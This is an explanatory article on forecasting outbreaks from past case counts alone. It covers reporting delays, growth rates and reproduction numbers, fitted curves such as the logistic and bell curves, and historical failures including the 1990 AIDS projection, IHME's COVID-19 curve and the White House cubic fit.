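# Forecasting an outbreak from past case counts alone

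## What a case count measures and what a forecast claims

Epidemic forecasting means predicting how many people an outbreak will infect, hospitalize or kill over the coming days, weeks or months. Health services use these predictions to plan beds, staff and supplies. Forecasters can use many kinds of data, but the simplest method needs only past case counts. A plot of new cases per day or week is called the epidemic curve, and a forecaster who works from the curve alone tries to predict how it will continue.

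Forecasting from past case counts alone can do reasonably well over a week or two but often fails over months, partly because of what the counts measure. Xinhua's *Ebola cases top 11,000 at 6-month mark, challenges remain* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, put the Ebola outbreak centred on the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) at 11,145 confirmed cases and 5,437 deaths. The case count includes only people whose infection had been confirmed and whose record had reached the agency by then, not everyone who had caught the virus.

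### From an infection to a published figure

An infection goes through several steps before it appears in a published case count. Every step takes time, and most lose some cases. Symptoms, if they appear, begin some days after infection. Some infections stay so mild that the person never seeks care, and those usually go uncounted. A person who does see a doctor may not be tested, and the test may miss the infection. If the result is positive, the laboratory tells a health office, which passes the report upward until a national agency adds the case to a total and publishes it.

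*Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays*, a study of COVID-19 in New York City, sorts these gaps into underreporting (the infection never enters the record), testing delay (from infection to test) and reporting delay (from test to published result). The length of the delays depends on the disease and the reporting system. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives a sample timetable for food poisoning in its *Foodborne Outbreak Investigation Timeline*. A person eats contaminated food on day 1, feels sick on day 3 and sees a doctor on day 5. The clinical laboratory starts its tests on day 6 and identifies the germ on day 9. Shipping the bacteria to a public health laboratory takes up to a week, and genetic sequencing there lasts until about day 21. CDC scientists link the case to an outbreak on day 23. The official number of illnesses can therefore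 keep rising for weeks after shops have stopped selling the food. An ordinary case count doesn't need genetic matching and can be quicker, but it isn't always. For dengue in Thailand in 2014, reports went from hospital to district to province to the national centre. *Challenges in Real-Time Prediction of Infectious Disease* gives delays of 1 to 50 weeks after the first symptoms, with half of the cases arriving within five weeks.

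A new outbreak adds a further delay at the start, because nobody counts cases until someone recognises the disease. In the 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus, the earliest documented onset of symptoms was on 24 April, and the DRC's national laboratory detected the virus on 14 May, in eight of 13 samples (Akem and Oben, *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, 2026). By August the World Health Organization (WHO) had moved the start back to February (ABC News, *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*, 2026), which means the epidemic was about three months old before official case counts began.

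The whole chain fits into one line of mathematics. *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* (2025) models surveillance as a delay followed by a loss. Write I_t for the infections that occur on day t, w_s for the probability that a case takes s days to reach the count, and ρ for the share of infections that ever reach it. The expected number of reported cases on day t is then

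C_t = ρ × (w_0·I_t + w_1·I_(t−1) + w_2·I_(t−2) + …).

The delays spread the infections of a single day over many days of reports, so a sharp turn in the epidemic appears as a gentle bend in the published curve. The share ρ, which epidemiologists call ascertainment, lowers the whole curve. In July 2026 WHO warned that the Ebola outbreak could be at least two to four times larger than the official figures, as allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) reported, which would put ρ at half or less. The paper also lets the share vary at random from day to day, as it does in real outbreaks.

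### Which cases, and on which date

News reports usually lead with the cumulative total, which includes every case counted so far, while forecasters mostly work with new cases. The outbreak tracker Global.health (2026) lists 456 new confirmed cases and 11,376 in all for the DRC, as of 14 November. A cumulative total falls only when an agency corrects it. If an outbreak produces 400, 300 and then 200 new cases in successive weeks, it is shrinking quickly, yet the cumulative total climbs from 400 to 700 to 900. A smooth line through cumulative totals also looks like a better fit than it is, because each total includes all the earlier cases.

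Daily case counts also depend on which date each case is assigned. The date of infection is best but rarely known, and the date when symptoms began is next best. Agencies most often record the date of the test or the report. *Bayesian back-calculation and nowcasting for line list data during the COVID-19 pandemic* explains that the availability of tests and the speed of laboratories then add noise unrelated to the disease. For example, a laboratory that clears a week's backlog on a Friday produces a spike that day. Global.health plots its Ebola curve by date of confirmation, so the curve partly reflects how fast laboratories work. England's national database has no onset dates for norovirus, so *An application of nowcasting methods* uses the date when staff collected the specimen instead.

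Onset dates have a drawback too, because many people who fell ill in the past few days have not yet been counted. The latest part of the curve is therefore too low and may bend downward while the epidemic is still growing. Statisticians call this right truncation. The simplest remedy, according to Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, is to drop the last few dates or flag them as unreliable. Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, a guide for American health departments, recommend onset dates and leave out the most recent ones, dropping a week in their worked example from Michigan. The Thai dengue forecasters left out about three months, so the "next" value they forecast was for a date already past.

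### Growth rate, doubling time and reproduction number

The growth rate, written r, is the proportional change in new cases per day, or more exactly the slope of their logarithm. If an area reports 200 new cases one week and 300 the next, then

r = ln(300/200) / 7 ≈ 0.058 per day,

or a little under 6 percent a day. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, here about 12 days. For slow growth, r and the daily percentage increase are nearly the same. They part company when growth is fast: Plus' *The growth rate of COVID-19*, from a mathematics magazine, notes that r = 0.35 means an increase of 42 percent a day, because the exact daily increase is e^r − 1.

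r is especially useful here because underreporting doesn't affect it if the fraction of cases reported stays constant. If surveillance catches only half of all cases each week, the two counts become 100 and 150, but r stays the same. If that fraction changes between weeks, the change looks like growth or decline in cases.

The reproduction number R is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. New infections increase when R is above 1 and decrease when it is below 1. R does not measure how fast infections spread. UKHSA's *The R value and growth rate* (2022), the British government's guidance, explains that two diseases can both have R = 2 while one takes years to produce those two infections and the other takes days. Calculating R from the growth rate r requires the generation interval, the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. If this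 interval always has the same length g, then R = e^(rg), a formula given in *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*. In the example above, the same two counts give R ≈ 1.3 if g = 5 days and R ≈ 2.4 if g = 15 days.

R depends on how the intervals vary from person to person as well as on their average. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives a more general formula that accounts for this variation. If the intervals follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 days, the formula reduces to R = 1 + rg, and R drops from 2.4 to about 1.9. A case series by itself can therefore be used to estimate a growth rate but not a reproduction number.

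Both measures also describe past transmission. UKHSA's last estimates for England, published in December 2022, were an R of 1.0 to 1.2 and growth of 0 to 4 percent a day. UKHSA said these described transmission two to three weeks earlier.

### The forecasting task

Let y_t be the number of new cases in week t, and let T be the latest week with a count. The task is to take y_1 to y_T, and nothing else, and give a probability distribution for y_(T+h):

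P(y_(T+h) | y_1, …, y_T).

The horizon h is the time from the latest data to the week being forecast. Any other measurement that might help, such as hospital admissions, the number of tests or the weather, is a covariate, and the strict version of the task excludes it. The forecaster predicts a future case count, with all the delays and losses described above, not the number of infections.

It is hard to forecast an outbreak from past case counts and nothing else. In *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease epidemics*, Wu and Cowling (2018) describe a model in which, given the counts C_0 to C_k, the next count follows a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts of independent events) with mean A_k × C_k. The multiplier A_k depends on the past counts and on two unknowns that the forecaster estimates from them: the number of people susceptible at the start and the initial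 reproduction number. But A_k also depends on the mean generation time, which Wu and Cowling had to get from a source other than the counts. They assumed 3 days for the 2009 influenza pandemic and 15 for smallpox. Simpler methods don't need a generation time, but a forecaster still has to choose a type of curve, and past epidemics inform that choice.

A distribution is more informative than the single number most people want. A forecast of "350 cases next week" gives no idea whether 500 would be a surprise. A forecaster can instead state a prediction interval, such as a 90 percent interval from 250 to 500. The forecaster is then claiming that, over many such forecasts, about nine in ten of the later values will fall inside their intervals. A single value does not refute this claim or do much to confirm it, so judging a forecaster takes many forecasts and an agreed way of scoring them.

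Judging a forecast also requires a comparison, usually with the persistence baseline, which predicts that the latest value will continue. If the latest count is 300, and nine in ten of the past week-to-week changes were smaller than 80 in either direction, the baseline for next week is 300 with a 90 percent interval from 220 to 380. This baseline uses no theory of disease, and a model that cannot beat it adds no predictive value.

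### Forecasts, nowcasts and scenario projections

People use the word "forecast" for several different claims. The workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness* records a complaint about this from Marc Baguelin, a modeller at Imperial College London. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software for collecting predictions from many teams, distinguishes three of these claims. A forecast predicts what will happen. A nowcast estimates the current state of an outbreak by correcting for reports that have yet to arrive. A scenario projection describes what would happen if certain conditions held, for example if a given share of people took a vaccine.

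Forecasts and nowcasts differ only in the date they estimate, and forecasters often place both on a single time scale. In FluSight, the CDC's yearly influenza forecasting exercise, teams predict each Wednesday at horizons of −1 to 3 weeks, where −1 is the week that has just ended and 0 is the current one. A project on coronavirus variants collects estimates for dates from 31 days back to 10 days ahead, because genetic sequences tend to arrive weeks late. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) calls all of these estimates nowcasts for simplicity. Forecasts and nowcasts can both be checked against later data.

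A scenario projection, unlike a forecast, describes what would happen if certain assumptions held. In June 2026, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) published CDC simulations of the Ebola outbreak over three months in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*. In the scenario that assumed 50 deaths by 24 May and isolation of 70 percent of patients, only about one simulation in 20 exceeded 10,000 cases. Reporting this as "the CDC gives a 5 percent chance of 10,000 cases" omits both assumptions and turns the result into a forecast that the CDC did not make. Such projections are also hard to check because, as Kerr and colleagues point out, the assumed conditions are unlikely ever to hold completely.

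Presenting projections as conditional scenarios can hide a bad model. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, an analysis of the DRC's official reports up to mid-July 2026, gave conditional totals of roughly 2,435 to 10,839 cases by 14 January 2027. The confirmed count passed the top of that range two months before that date. The range was too low as a forecast, but if it is treated as a set of scenarios, either the assumed conditions did not hold or the curves were wrong, and a reader has to check the stated assumptions to find out which. The range was also too wide to be much help to anyone ordering beds.

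The line between a projection and a forecast is not always sharp. Brouwer and colleagues call their calculations "status quo" projections because they assume that current growth will continue. From Michigan's data up to 1 November 2020, they projected 6,600 reported cases two weeks later, with a 95 percent interval of 4,100 to 12,000. The distinction makes little practical difference over two weeks, since conditions have little time to change, but it matters a great deal over six months. This is why forecasts usually keep to short horizons. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* lists human behaviour and new variants among the factors that become too uncertain further ahead.

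### Why anyone forecasts from counts alone

Early in an outbreak, forecasters often have little to use besides case counts. Antibody surveys, which show how many people have been infected, take time to organise, and nobody yet knows the generation interval well. Case counts are available from the first official report, and fitting a curve to them takes minutes on a laptop. The Cleveland Fed's *Two Approaches to Predicting the Path of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a comparison of forecasting methods by economists at a regional US central bank, adds the less obvious advantage that a forecaster who assumes nothing about how people behave cannot be wrong about it. The paper considers curve-fitting good at estimating new infections over the next few weeks. However, officials cannot use the method to predict the effect of closing schools.

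For longer horizons the method has three weaknesses. First, a small outbreak about to fade and a large one just getting started can produce much the same early counts. Wu and Cowling tested three models on simulated data and four real epidemics, and found that forecasts from the epidemic curve alone were unlikely to be robust before the peak. Second, the counts change after publication, so a forecaster may be extrapolating from recent figures that will soon be revised. Third, the counts leave out the causes of later spread. In November 2026, health workers could link only about 11 percent of new Ebola cases to known contacts, against a target of 95 percent. That gap matters a good deal to the outbreak's course, but a forecaster with only the case counts would not know about it.

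## How a curve is fitted to past cases and extended

A forecaster with nothing but case counts picks a formula for the epidemic curve, adjusts it until it runs close to the counts so far, and reads off its values at later dates. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its parameters. Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2024), in *GrowthPredict*, a tutorial for forecasting software, explain the standard way of choosing them, least squares. If f(t) is the curve's value in week t and y_t is the count, the computer searches for the parameters that make

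Σ (f(t) − y_t)²

as small as possible. To get a prediction interval, the software adds random noise to the fitted curve to make 300 artificial series, refits the formula to each of them, and takes the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the resulting forecasts. All 300 series come from the same formula, though. The interval allows for noise in the counts but leaves out the possibility that the epidemic follows some other curve.

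### Exponential, logistic and Richards curves

Forecasters usually write these formulas for cumulative cases, C(t), and fit the rate of change, C′(t), to the new cases. The exponential curve has a constant growth rate r:

C′ = rC, so C(t) = C0·e^(rt),

where C0 is the number of cases at the start. Fitting it yields r, and from r the doubling time. The formula assumes that r will never change, so it has no peak and no end. On this curve, an outbreak with 1,000 cases and a doubling time of 12 days would infect everyone on Earth in about nine months. A variant, the generalized-growth model, has a second parameter p between 0 and 1:

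C′ = rC^p.

At p = 1 growth is exponential. At p = ½ cumulative cases rise roughly with the square of time, and at p = 0 the number of new cases per day stays constant. The number of new cases per day never falls on this curve. Chowell and colleagues would expect slower-than-exponential growth for Ebola, which spreads through close contact.

The logistic curve adds a ceiling K, the final number of cases:

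C′ = rC(1 − C/K), so C(t) = K / (1 + ((K − C0)/C0)·e^(−rt)).

On a logistic curve, cumulative cases C grow almost exponentially while C is small compared with the final total K, and growth slows to a stop as C approaches K. The fit yields K and the growth rate r, which determine the peak: new cases are highest when C = K/2, at rK/4 per day. With a starting count C0 = 100, r = 0.06 per day and K = 10,000, the peak comes around day 77 at 150 new cases a day. The formula puts the peak at the halfway point whatever the data look like. When Artzrouni and Heilig fitted a logistic curve to AIDS cases in five European countries, they got a peak in the early to mid-1990s. The fit therefore implied that half of all the people who would ever develop AIDS in those countries would have done so by then.

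The Richards curve loosens this with a shape parameter a:

C′ = rC[1 − (C/K)^a], so C(t) = K / [1 + ((K/C0)^a − 1)·e^(−art)]^(1/a).

When a = 1, this is the logistic curve. For any a, new cases peak when cumulative cases reach a share (1 + a)^(−1/a) of the final total, which is 44 percent for a = 0.5 and 58 percent for a = 2. A small a therefore means a fast rise and a long tail. The forecaster estimates r, K and a, but can estimate little about a from the counts until the curve has begun to bend.

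In the related Gompertz curve, C′ = rC·e^(−bt), the growth rate falls by a fixed percentage every day, and the peak comes when cases reach 37 percent of the final total. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) still combines logistic, Gompertz and Richards curves in an ensemble, a forecast built from several models. All three curves assume a single peak and a fixed final size. Chowell and colleagues advise checking the counts for several peaks or a plateau before fitting such a curve, since either suggests that it is the wrong choice.

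### The symmetric bell curve

The bell curve describes new cases directly:

y(t) = A·exp(−(t − m)² / 2s²),

with a height A, a peak date m and a width s. Its logarithm is a parabola, ln y = α + βt + γt², so a forecaster can fit it by ordinary regression on the logarithms of the counts. If γ is negative, the peak comes at t = −β/(2γ). If γ is positive, the fitted curve bends upward and has no peak. The growth rate on a bell curve is β + 2γt, which falls by the same amount every day. The formula thus assumes that whatever slowdown the data show will carry on at a steady pace through the peak and down the other side, and that the decline will mirror the growth.

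On 2 April 2020, Linton (2020), in *When will the Covid-19 pandemic peak?*, fitted this curve to the last 21 days of COVID-19 cases in each of 30 countries. Linton chose a parabola because it was the simplest formula that matched China's epidemic, which had already peaked. For the United Kingdom, the fitted curve peaked around 17 April at about 8,000 cases a day, with about 255,000 cases in total. The 95 percent interval for the date of the peak was plus or minus 31 days, from mid-March, two weeks before the forecast was made, to mid-May. For the Philippines, the predicted peak was 277 days away, plus or minus 84 years. The interval was so wide because the Philippine curve was almost straight, and the date of the peak depends on how much the curve bends.

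### Autoregression and exponential smoothing

Other methods assume no overall shape. An autoregression predicts each count from the ones before it. The simplest version is

y_(t+1) = c + φ·y_t + noise.

The forecaster estimates c and φ from past pairs of weeks, predicts next week's count, and uses that prediction to forecast the week after. As this repeats, the forecast gradually returns to a long-run average of c/(1 − φ) if φ is below 1, and grows exponentially if φ is above 1. With φ = 1 and c = 0, the forecast is the persistence baseline.

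Exponential smoothing keeps a running level L, which the forecaster updates with every new count:

L_t = w·y_t + (1 − w)·L_(t−1).

Forecasters estimate the weight w, which is between 0 and 1, and use the latest level as the forecast for every future week. If w = 0.5 and the level was 200, a new count of 300 raises the level to 250. The method smooths out noise well but lags behind a growing epidemic, so forecasters often add a second equation for the trend and extend that trend in a straight line.

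Neither method estimates an outbreak's final size or has a built-in turning point. Both assume that recent trends, and the variation around them, will stay roughly the same in the short term, as the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Prediction is hard* (2020). When the trend changes, they fail, however carefully the forecaster has worked out the uncertainty. The assumption often holds over a week or two. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) combined linear and exponential extrapolations of deaths in American counties. Its intervals contained about 95 percent of the later counts on average, partly because many counties had few or no deaths.

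### Farr's law and the AIDS projection

The idea that epidemics follow a bell curve goes back to William Farr, who compiled England's mortality statistics in the nineteenth century. In 1840, Farr noticed that deaths in a smallpox epidemic rose and fell roughly symmetrically. In 1866, he used a similar regularity to predict the end of a cattle plague outbreak. Cases were still rising from one four-week period to the next, but the ratio of each period's cases to the previous period's was shrinking. *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic* describes his prediction as probably the first mathematical forecast of an epidemic.

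Suppose an outbreak produces 100, 300, 600 and 800 cases in successive periods. The ratios are 3, 2 and 1.33, each two-thirds of the one before. If that pattern continues, the next ratios are 0.89 and 0.59, and cases fall to about 711 and then 421. When the ratios shrink by a constant factor, the logarithms of the counts lie on a parabola, so the counts follow a bell curve exactly. In the early twentieth century, John Brownlee formalized Farr's observation by fitting the normal distribution to epidemics.

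In March 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir, of the University of Southern California, applied Farr's law to AIDS in the United States. *Applying Farr's Law to project the drug overdose mortality epidemic* (Darakjy, Brady and colleagues, 2014) describes Bregman and Langmuir's procedure. The forecaster divides each year's cases by the previous year's to get a first ratio, then divides each first ratio by the one before it to get a second ratio. The forecaster picks a constant value for the second ratio and multiplies by it to project later first ratios, which in turn give the later case counts. For AIDS the constant was 0.8647, which corresponds to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.6 years, according to *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* (Nishiura, 2007).

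The counts from 1982 to 1987 lay close to such a curve. When extended, the curve peaked in late 1988 and gave a total of about 200,000 cases. The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990) printed the yearly projections. The last, 921 cases for 1995, nearly matches the 1982 count of 920, which shows the curve's symmetry. *AIDS cases and deaths, by year and age group* lists diagnoses through December 1999, which can be compared with the projections.

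| Year | Used or projected in 1990 | Adult and adolescent cases diagnosed, as later recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 (last year of data) | 19,333 | 28,564 |
| 1988 | 21,978 | 35,447 |
| 1989 | 21,604 | 42,674 |
| 1990 | 18,363 | 48,634 |
| 1995 | 921 | 68,505 |

The two columns count slightly different things. The CDC widened its definition of AIDS in late 1987 and again in 1993, and the figure for 1987 was later raised by almost half. But these differences explain little of the error. The projection put cases in 1995 at about a twentieth of their 1987 level, while the later table put them at 2.4 times that level. Reported cases had also passed the projected total before the definition changed in 1993. CDC's *The Second 100,000 Cases of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome* reports 206,392 cases by the end of 1991. By the end of 2000 the count was 774,467, according to CDC's *HIV and AIDS*.

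The real peak is harder to date because the 1993 definition of AIDS inflated diagnoses around that year. Counts of the infections that mark advanced AIDS depend less on the definition, and CancerNetwork, a medical news site, reports that 1996 was the first year in which these infections did not increase. By that measure, the peak came about seven years later than the bell curve predicted.

Bregman and Langmuir were right that growth was slowing. In the later figures, cases grew by 24 percent in 1988, 20 percent in 1989 and 14 percent in 1990. But the second ratio was about 0.97 and then 0.95, far from 0.8647, and in 1991 growth sped up again. Nishiura mainly objects that Bregman and Langmuir gave no reason why AIDS should follow a bell curve. People develop AIDS years after infection, and the delay is skewed, with some people staying well much longer than average. A survey from the late 1980s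 had also put the number of Americans with HIV at about five times the projected total of AIDS cases.

The medical journal that published the study ran two critical editorials alongside it, written by researchers at the CDC and the National Cancer Institute. The journal's editor, George Lundberg, told reporters that three "world-class" reviewers had urged publication and that the historical approach might possibly be right.

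In 2014, Darakjy and colleagues revived the method and applied it to deaths from drug overdoses. They averaged the second ratios for 2007 to 2011, got 0.9876, and projected a peak in 2016–17 followed by a decline to 41,686 deaths in 2022. *The American fentanyl epidemic* (Wickizer, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70,813 Americans died that year of unintentional fentanyl overdoses alone. The average obscured a steady rise in the five ratios, which were 0.906, 0.968, 1.003, 1.020 and 1.041. A second ratio above 1 means that growth is accelerating, so a forecaster who used the latest value instead of the average would have projected no peak. Neither choice is well justified, but whether a forecast includes a peak shouldn't depend on how many years are averaged.

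### The IHME curve for COVID-19 deaths

Thirty years after the AIDS projection, a bell curve reached the White House. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute at the University of Washington, published forecasts of COVID-19 deaths for every American state from late March 2020. Its curve for cumulative deaths per head was

D(t) = (p/2)·[1 + erf(α(t − β))],

where erf, the error function, is essentially the running total of a bell curve. Daily deaths therefore follow the bell itself. The fit yields p, the level at which the total finally settles, β, the date of the peak, and α, which sets how steeply deaths rise and fall.

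In March deaths were still rising in almost every state, so American data contained very little information about the peak. IHME therefore used data from places where the epidemic was further along, at first Wuhan, where deaths had fallen after a lockdown, and from April also parts of Italy and Spain. It adjusted for when each state had introduced social distancing, so its forecast was not strictly based on counts alone. But it assumed that deaths in American states would fall after the peak much as they had in those places. The Cleveland Fed economists point out that nobody can test the curve's symmetry until deaths have started to fall.

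In *Learning as We Go* (2020), Marchant, Samia and colleagues checked the forecasts against reported deaths. For 30 March to 2 April, the 95 percent intervals published a day ahead contained the actual count in only 24 to 49 percent of states. Forecasts made closer to the date were not reliably better. For 1 April, the intervals published three days ahead contained the count in 43 percent of states, compared with 24 percent for those published the day before. The errors also changed direction, with the count below the interval in 47 percent of states on 30 March and above it in 51 percent on 31 March.

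Some of this probably reflects the working-week schedule for reporting deaths. Counts tend to be low after the weekend, and 30 March was a Monday. A smooth curve can't follow this weekly pattern, but an interval for reported deaths should be wide enough to allow for it, and IHME's intervals were far too narrow.

IHME updated the model several times in April. Coverage for next-day forecasts rose to between 74 and 100 percent, but Marchant and colleagues attribute this to wider intervals, since the central predictions had not become more accurate. In the second half of the month, the model mostly predicted too few deaths. Its symmetric curve required deaths to fall as fast as they had risen.

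In early May IHME replaced its pure curve with a hybrid, in which a fitted curve of deaths feeds a model of transmission from person to person. Its forecast for total American deaths by early August nearly doubled, to 134,475, as Mediaite's *FLASHBACK* (2020) reports. The new intervals were narrower, and coverage over the next three days was only 45, 33 and 23 percent, with most of the misses on the high side. The second and third of those days were a Sunday and a Monday, so the weekly rhythm may again be part of the reason. The revision looks better over a longer period. The Cleveland Fed found that the projections from May and June matched deaths quite well into mid-July.

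Curve fitting was not the only method that produced poor long-range forecasts in March. Ohio State University modeled how the virus passes through networks of contacts, and the Cleveland Fed judged that model's long-range forecasts from March no better than IHME's. Both models missed the second wave. The builders of a transmission model can, however, ask which assumption about contacts was wrong, whereas IHME's α, β and p don't correspond to such assumptions.

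### The White House's cubic fit

On 5 May 2020 the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president on the economy, posted a chart of daily COVID-19 deaths with several curves drawn through them. The lowest curve came from the economist Kevin Hassett. The Washington Post reported that it had deaths falling to almost nothing by 15 May. Hassett had used a basic function in Excel, according to Business Insider's *White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett created a baffling 'cubic model'* (2020). StatsChat gives the equation:

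ln(deaths + 0.5) = −0.0000393t³ + 0.00804t² − 0.329t − 0.865,

where t is the day of the year. A cubic can bend twice, and regression chooses the four coefficients that best match the deaths on record. The formula gives roughly 1,700 deaths on 30 April, 70 on 15 May and none by the start of June. In reality more than a thousand Americans a day were still dying in the middle of May.

The crash comes from the t³ term, which outweighs all the others far enough from the data. Because its coefficient is negative, predicted deaths must go to zero. If the coefficient had been slightly positive, the same method would have predicted deaths growing without limit. Extended backwards, the equation gives more than 30 million deaths on 1 December 2019. As Lumley notes, nothing in the fitting distinguishes the future from the past, so there is little more reason to believe the curve in one direction than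 in the other. The objection still applies if the curve is fitted to the logarithm of deaths. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who reproduced the fit with a few lines of code in Three-Toed Sloth's *How Not to Fit a Trend* (2020), called it "blind, idiot curve-fitting" with or without the logarithm.

The council defended the curve by saying it was never a forecast. Its post, which the blog Balloon Juice reproduces, describes "a curve-fitting exercise to summarize COVID-19's observed trajectory" and says that curve fitting can make irregular data easier to see. This is true of smoothing, and Lumley agrees that a smooth line through the weekly ups and downs can show the current trend more clearly. But a smoothing line should stop at the last data point, and this one continued into the future beside IHME's projections. Officials also seem to have treated it as a forecast. Mother Jones' *Lying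 With Statistics, COVID-19 Edition* (2020) quotes a news report that White House officials had been relying on IHME's model and the cubic model to make decisions about reopening.

### Describing a finished epidemic and predicting an unfinished one

Curve fitting works much better on epidemics that are over. Chowell and colleagues fitted the generalized logistic curve to 32 weekly counts from the 2022 American mpox epidemic. The curve's three parameters were enough to describe the whole epidemic, and every count fell inside the 95 percent interval. They estimated the growth parameter p at about 0.8 to 0.9, which means growth a little slower than exponential, and the logistic ceiling K at about 28,000 to 30,000 cases. Epidemiologists can compare estimates like these across outbreaks.

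Forecasters can also fit a curve early, after a few generations of infection, if it has only two parameters to estimate. *Understanding the early dynamics of the 2014 porcine epidemic diarrhea virus (PEDV)* used such a curve on an outbreak among pig farms in Ontario. One parameter sets the initial growth from each generation of infected farms to the next, and the other sets how quickly control measures slow that growth. The formula gives another bell curve in which the ratio between successive generations shrinks by a constant factor, as in Farr's method.

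The mpox fit was fairly easy because by December 2022 the counts included the rise, the peak and almost all of the decline. The final size K was close to the sum of the reported cases, and any formula that passed near the points would have given about the same answer. In an unfinished epidemic, K also includes the cases still to come, and the estimate of those depends on the formula. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) found that outbreak data often give a poor estimate of the final size even when the model is correct.

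Quite different curves can fit the early counts equally well. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, therefore recommend reporting how far apart the upper and lower limits for each parameter are. If the limits for K are 5,000 and 50,000, the forecaster has estimated the final size only to within a factor of ten, however well the curve fits. In their simulations, the gap between the limits generally shrank as the series grew longer.

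Statistical rules for choosing between formulas don't remove the difficulty either. *GrowthPredict* uses the corrected Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters to discourage needlessly complicated curves. But the criterion compares the formulas only on counts already recorded. In 1990, those were six years of rising AIDS cases. They closely fitted the left half of a bell curve, and there were no data yet on the right half.

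## Why early counts do not determine the peak or the end

The AIDS projection of 1990 relied on the rising half of a curve, and epidemics of very different sizes can have almost the same rising half. Suppose two outbreaks follow the logistic curve exactly. Both start with 10 cases and grow at r = 0.2 a day, so cases double every three and a half days at first. One will end at K = 10,000 cases and the other at K = 100,000.

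| Day | Cumulative cases if K = 10,000 | Cumulative cases if K = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73 | 74 |
| 20 | 518 | 543 |
| 30 | 2,880 | 3,880 |
| 40 | 7,490 | 22,970 |
| 60 | 9,900 | 94,200 |

On day 20 the totals differ by 25 cases, or 5 percent. If cases were independent events, chance alone would give a total of this size a standard deviation of about 23, and real counts are noisier than that. The forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate r from the same data. If the larger outbreak grew at 0.1976 a day instead of 0.2, it would have 518 cases on day 20, the same as the smaller one.

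On day 20 the smaller outbreak has reached about 5 percent of its final size and the larger about 0.5 percent, so neither has slowed much. By day 30 the totals differ by 35 percent, which is easy to notice. But the smaller outbreak peaks around day 35, at 500 new cases a day, and the larger around day 46, at 5,000 a day. Even a forecaster who knows that the curve is logistic therefore learns of the smaller outbreak's peak only a few days ahead.

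### Errors in the growth rate compound

Over short horizons, a forecast depends less on the outbreak's final size than on its growth rate. If a forecaster extends exponential growth for h days with a rate that is wrong by e per day, the forecast is wrong by a factor of exp(e × h). For an error of 0.02 per day, the factor is 1.15 after one week, 1.32 after two, 1.75 after four and about 3.1 after eight. A hospital can probably cope with a forecast that is 15 percent off, but one that is off by a factor of three is useless for planning beds.

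An error of 0.02 in r is common. In the earlier example of 200 and then 300 weekly cases, where r was about 0.058 a day, chance variation in the two counts alone gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.033 to 0.084. More weeks of data narrow the interval if growth has been constant. If growth has been slowing, a long series gives a precise estimate of an average rate that no longer applies. Using only the most recent weeks gives an estimate of the current rate, but a noisy one.

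### The Spanish epidemic of March 2020

Slowing growth may not mean that the peak is coming. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) showed why in *Predictability*, using Spanish COVID-19 data. They started from the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed (recovered or dead) people, and added a group of susceptible people in confinement, who cannot catch the virus while there. People enter confinement at a rate q per day and leave at a rate p. Infected people transmit the virus at a rate β and stop being infectious at a rate γ.

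As long as only a small part of the population has caught the virus, the growth rate t days after confinement starts is

r(t) = β × [p + q·e^(−(p+q)t)] / (p + q) − γ.

The fraction, which is the share of people still moving about, starts at 1 and falls towards p/(p + q). If βp/(p + q) is smaller than γ, the growth rate eventually turns negative, and the epidemic peaks and shrinks. If it is larger, growth slows for a while and then continues exponentially at a lower rate, until susceptible people start to run out. The curve bends in both cases, but logistic and Gompertz curves can't represent the second, because any slowdown in them is an approach to a fixed final size.

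Spain closed its schools on 11 March and went into lockdown on 14 March. Castro and colleagues fitted the model to the number of active cases from 1 to 29 March, together with daily recoveries and deaths, and examined the full range of parameter values consistent with the data. The fitted curve closely matched the counts, but the 95 percent range for the following weeks included both a levelling off and continued exponential growth. Only 26 percent of the possible parameter values led to a peak through confinement. Uncertainty was greatest in the regions closest to the threshold.

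With the median parameter values (β = 0.425, q = 0.062, p = 0.007 and γ = 0.021), the growth rate falls from 0.40 to 0.022 a day, and cases keep doubling about once a month. If 0.3 percent of confined people leave confinement each day instead of 0.7 percent, the epidemic peaks in early June. Yet on 29 March, the last day of data, the numbers of active cases in these two versions differ by only 6 percent.

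Active cases in Spain peaked around 18 April. This doesn't show that 26 percent was too low, since an event with that probability happens about one time in four. Conditions also changed on 30 March, the day after the last data point, when Spain closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks. Castro and colleagues think the closure may have helped bring about the peak. A forecaster could not have learned of that decision from the counts up to 29 March.

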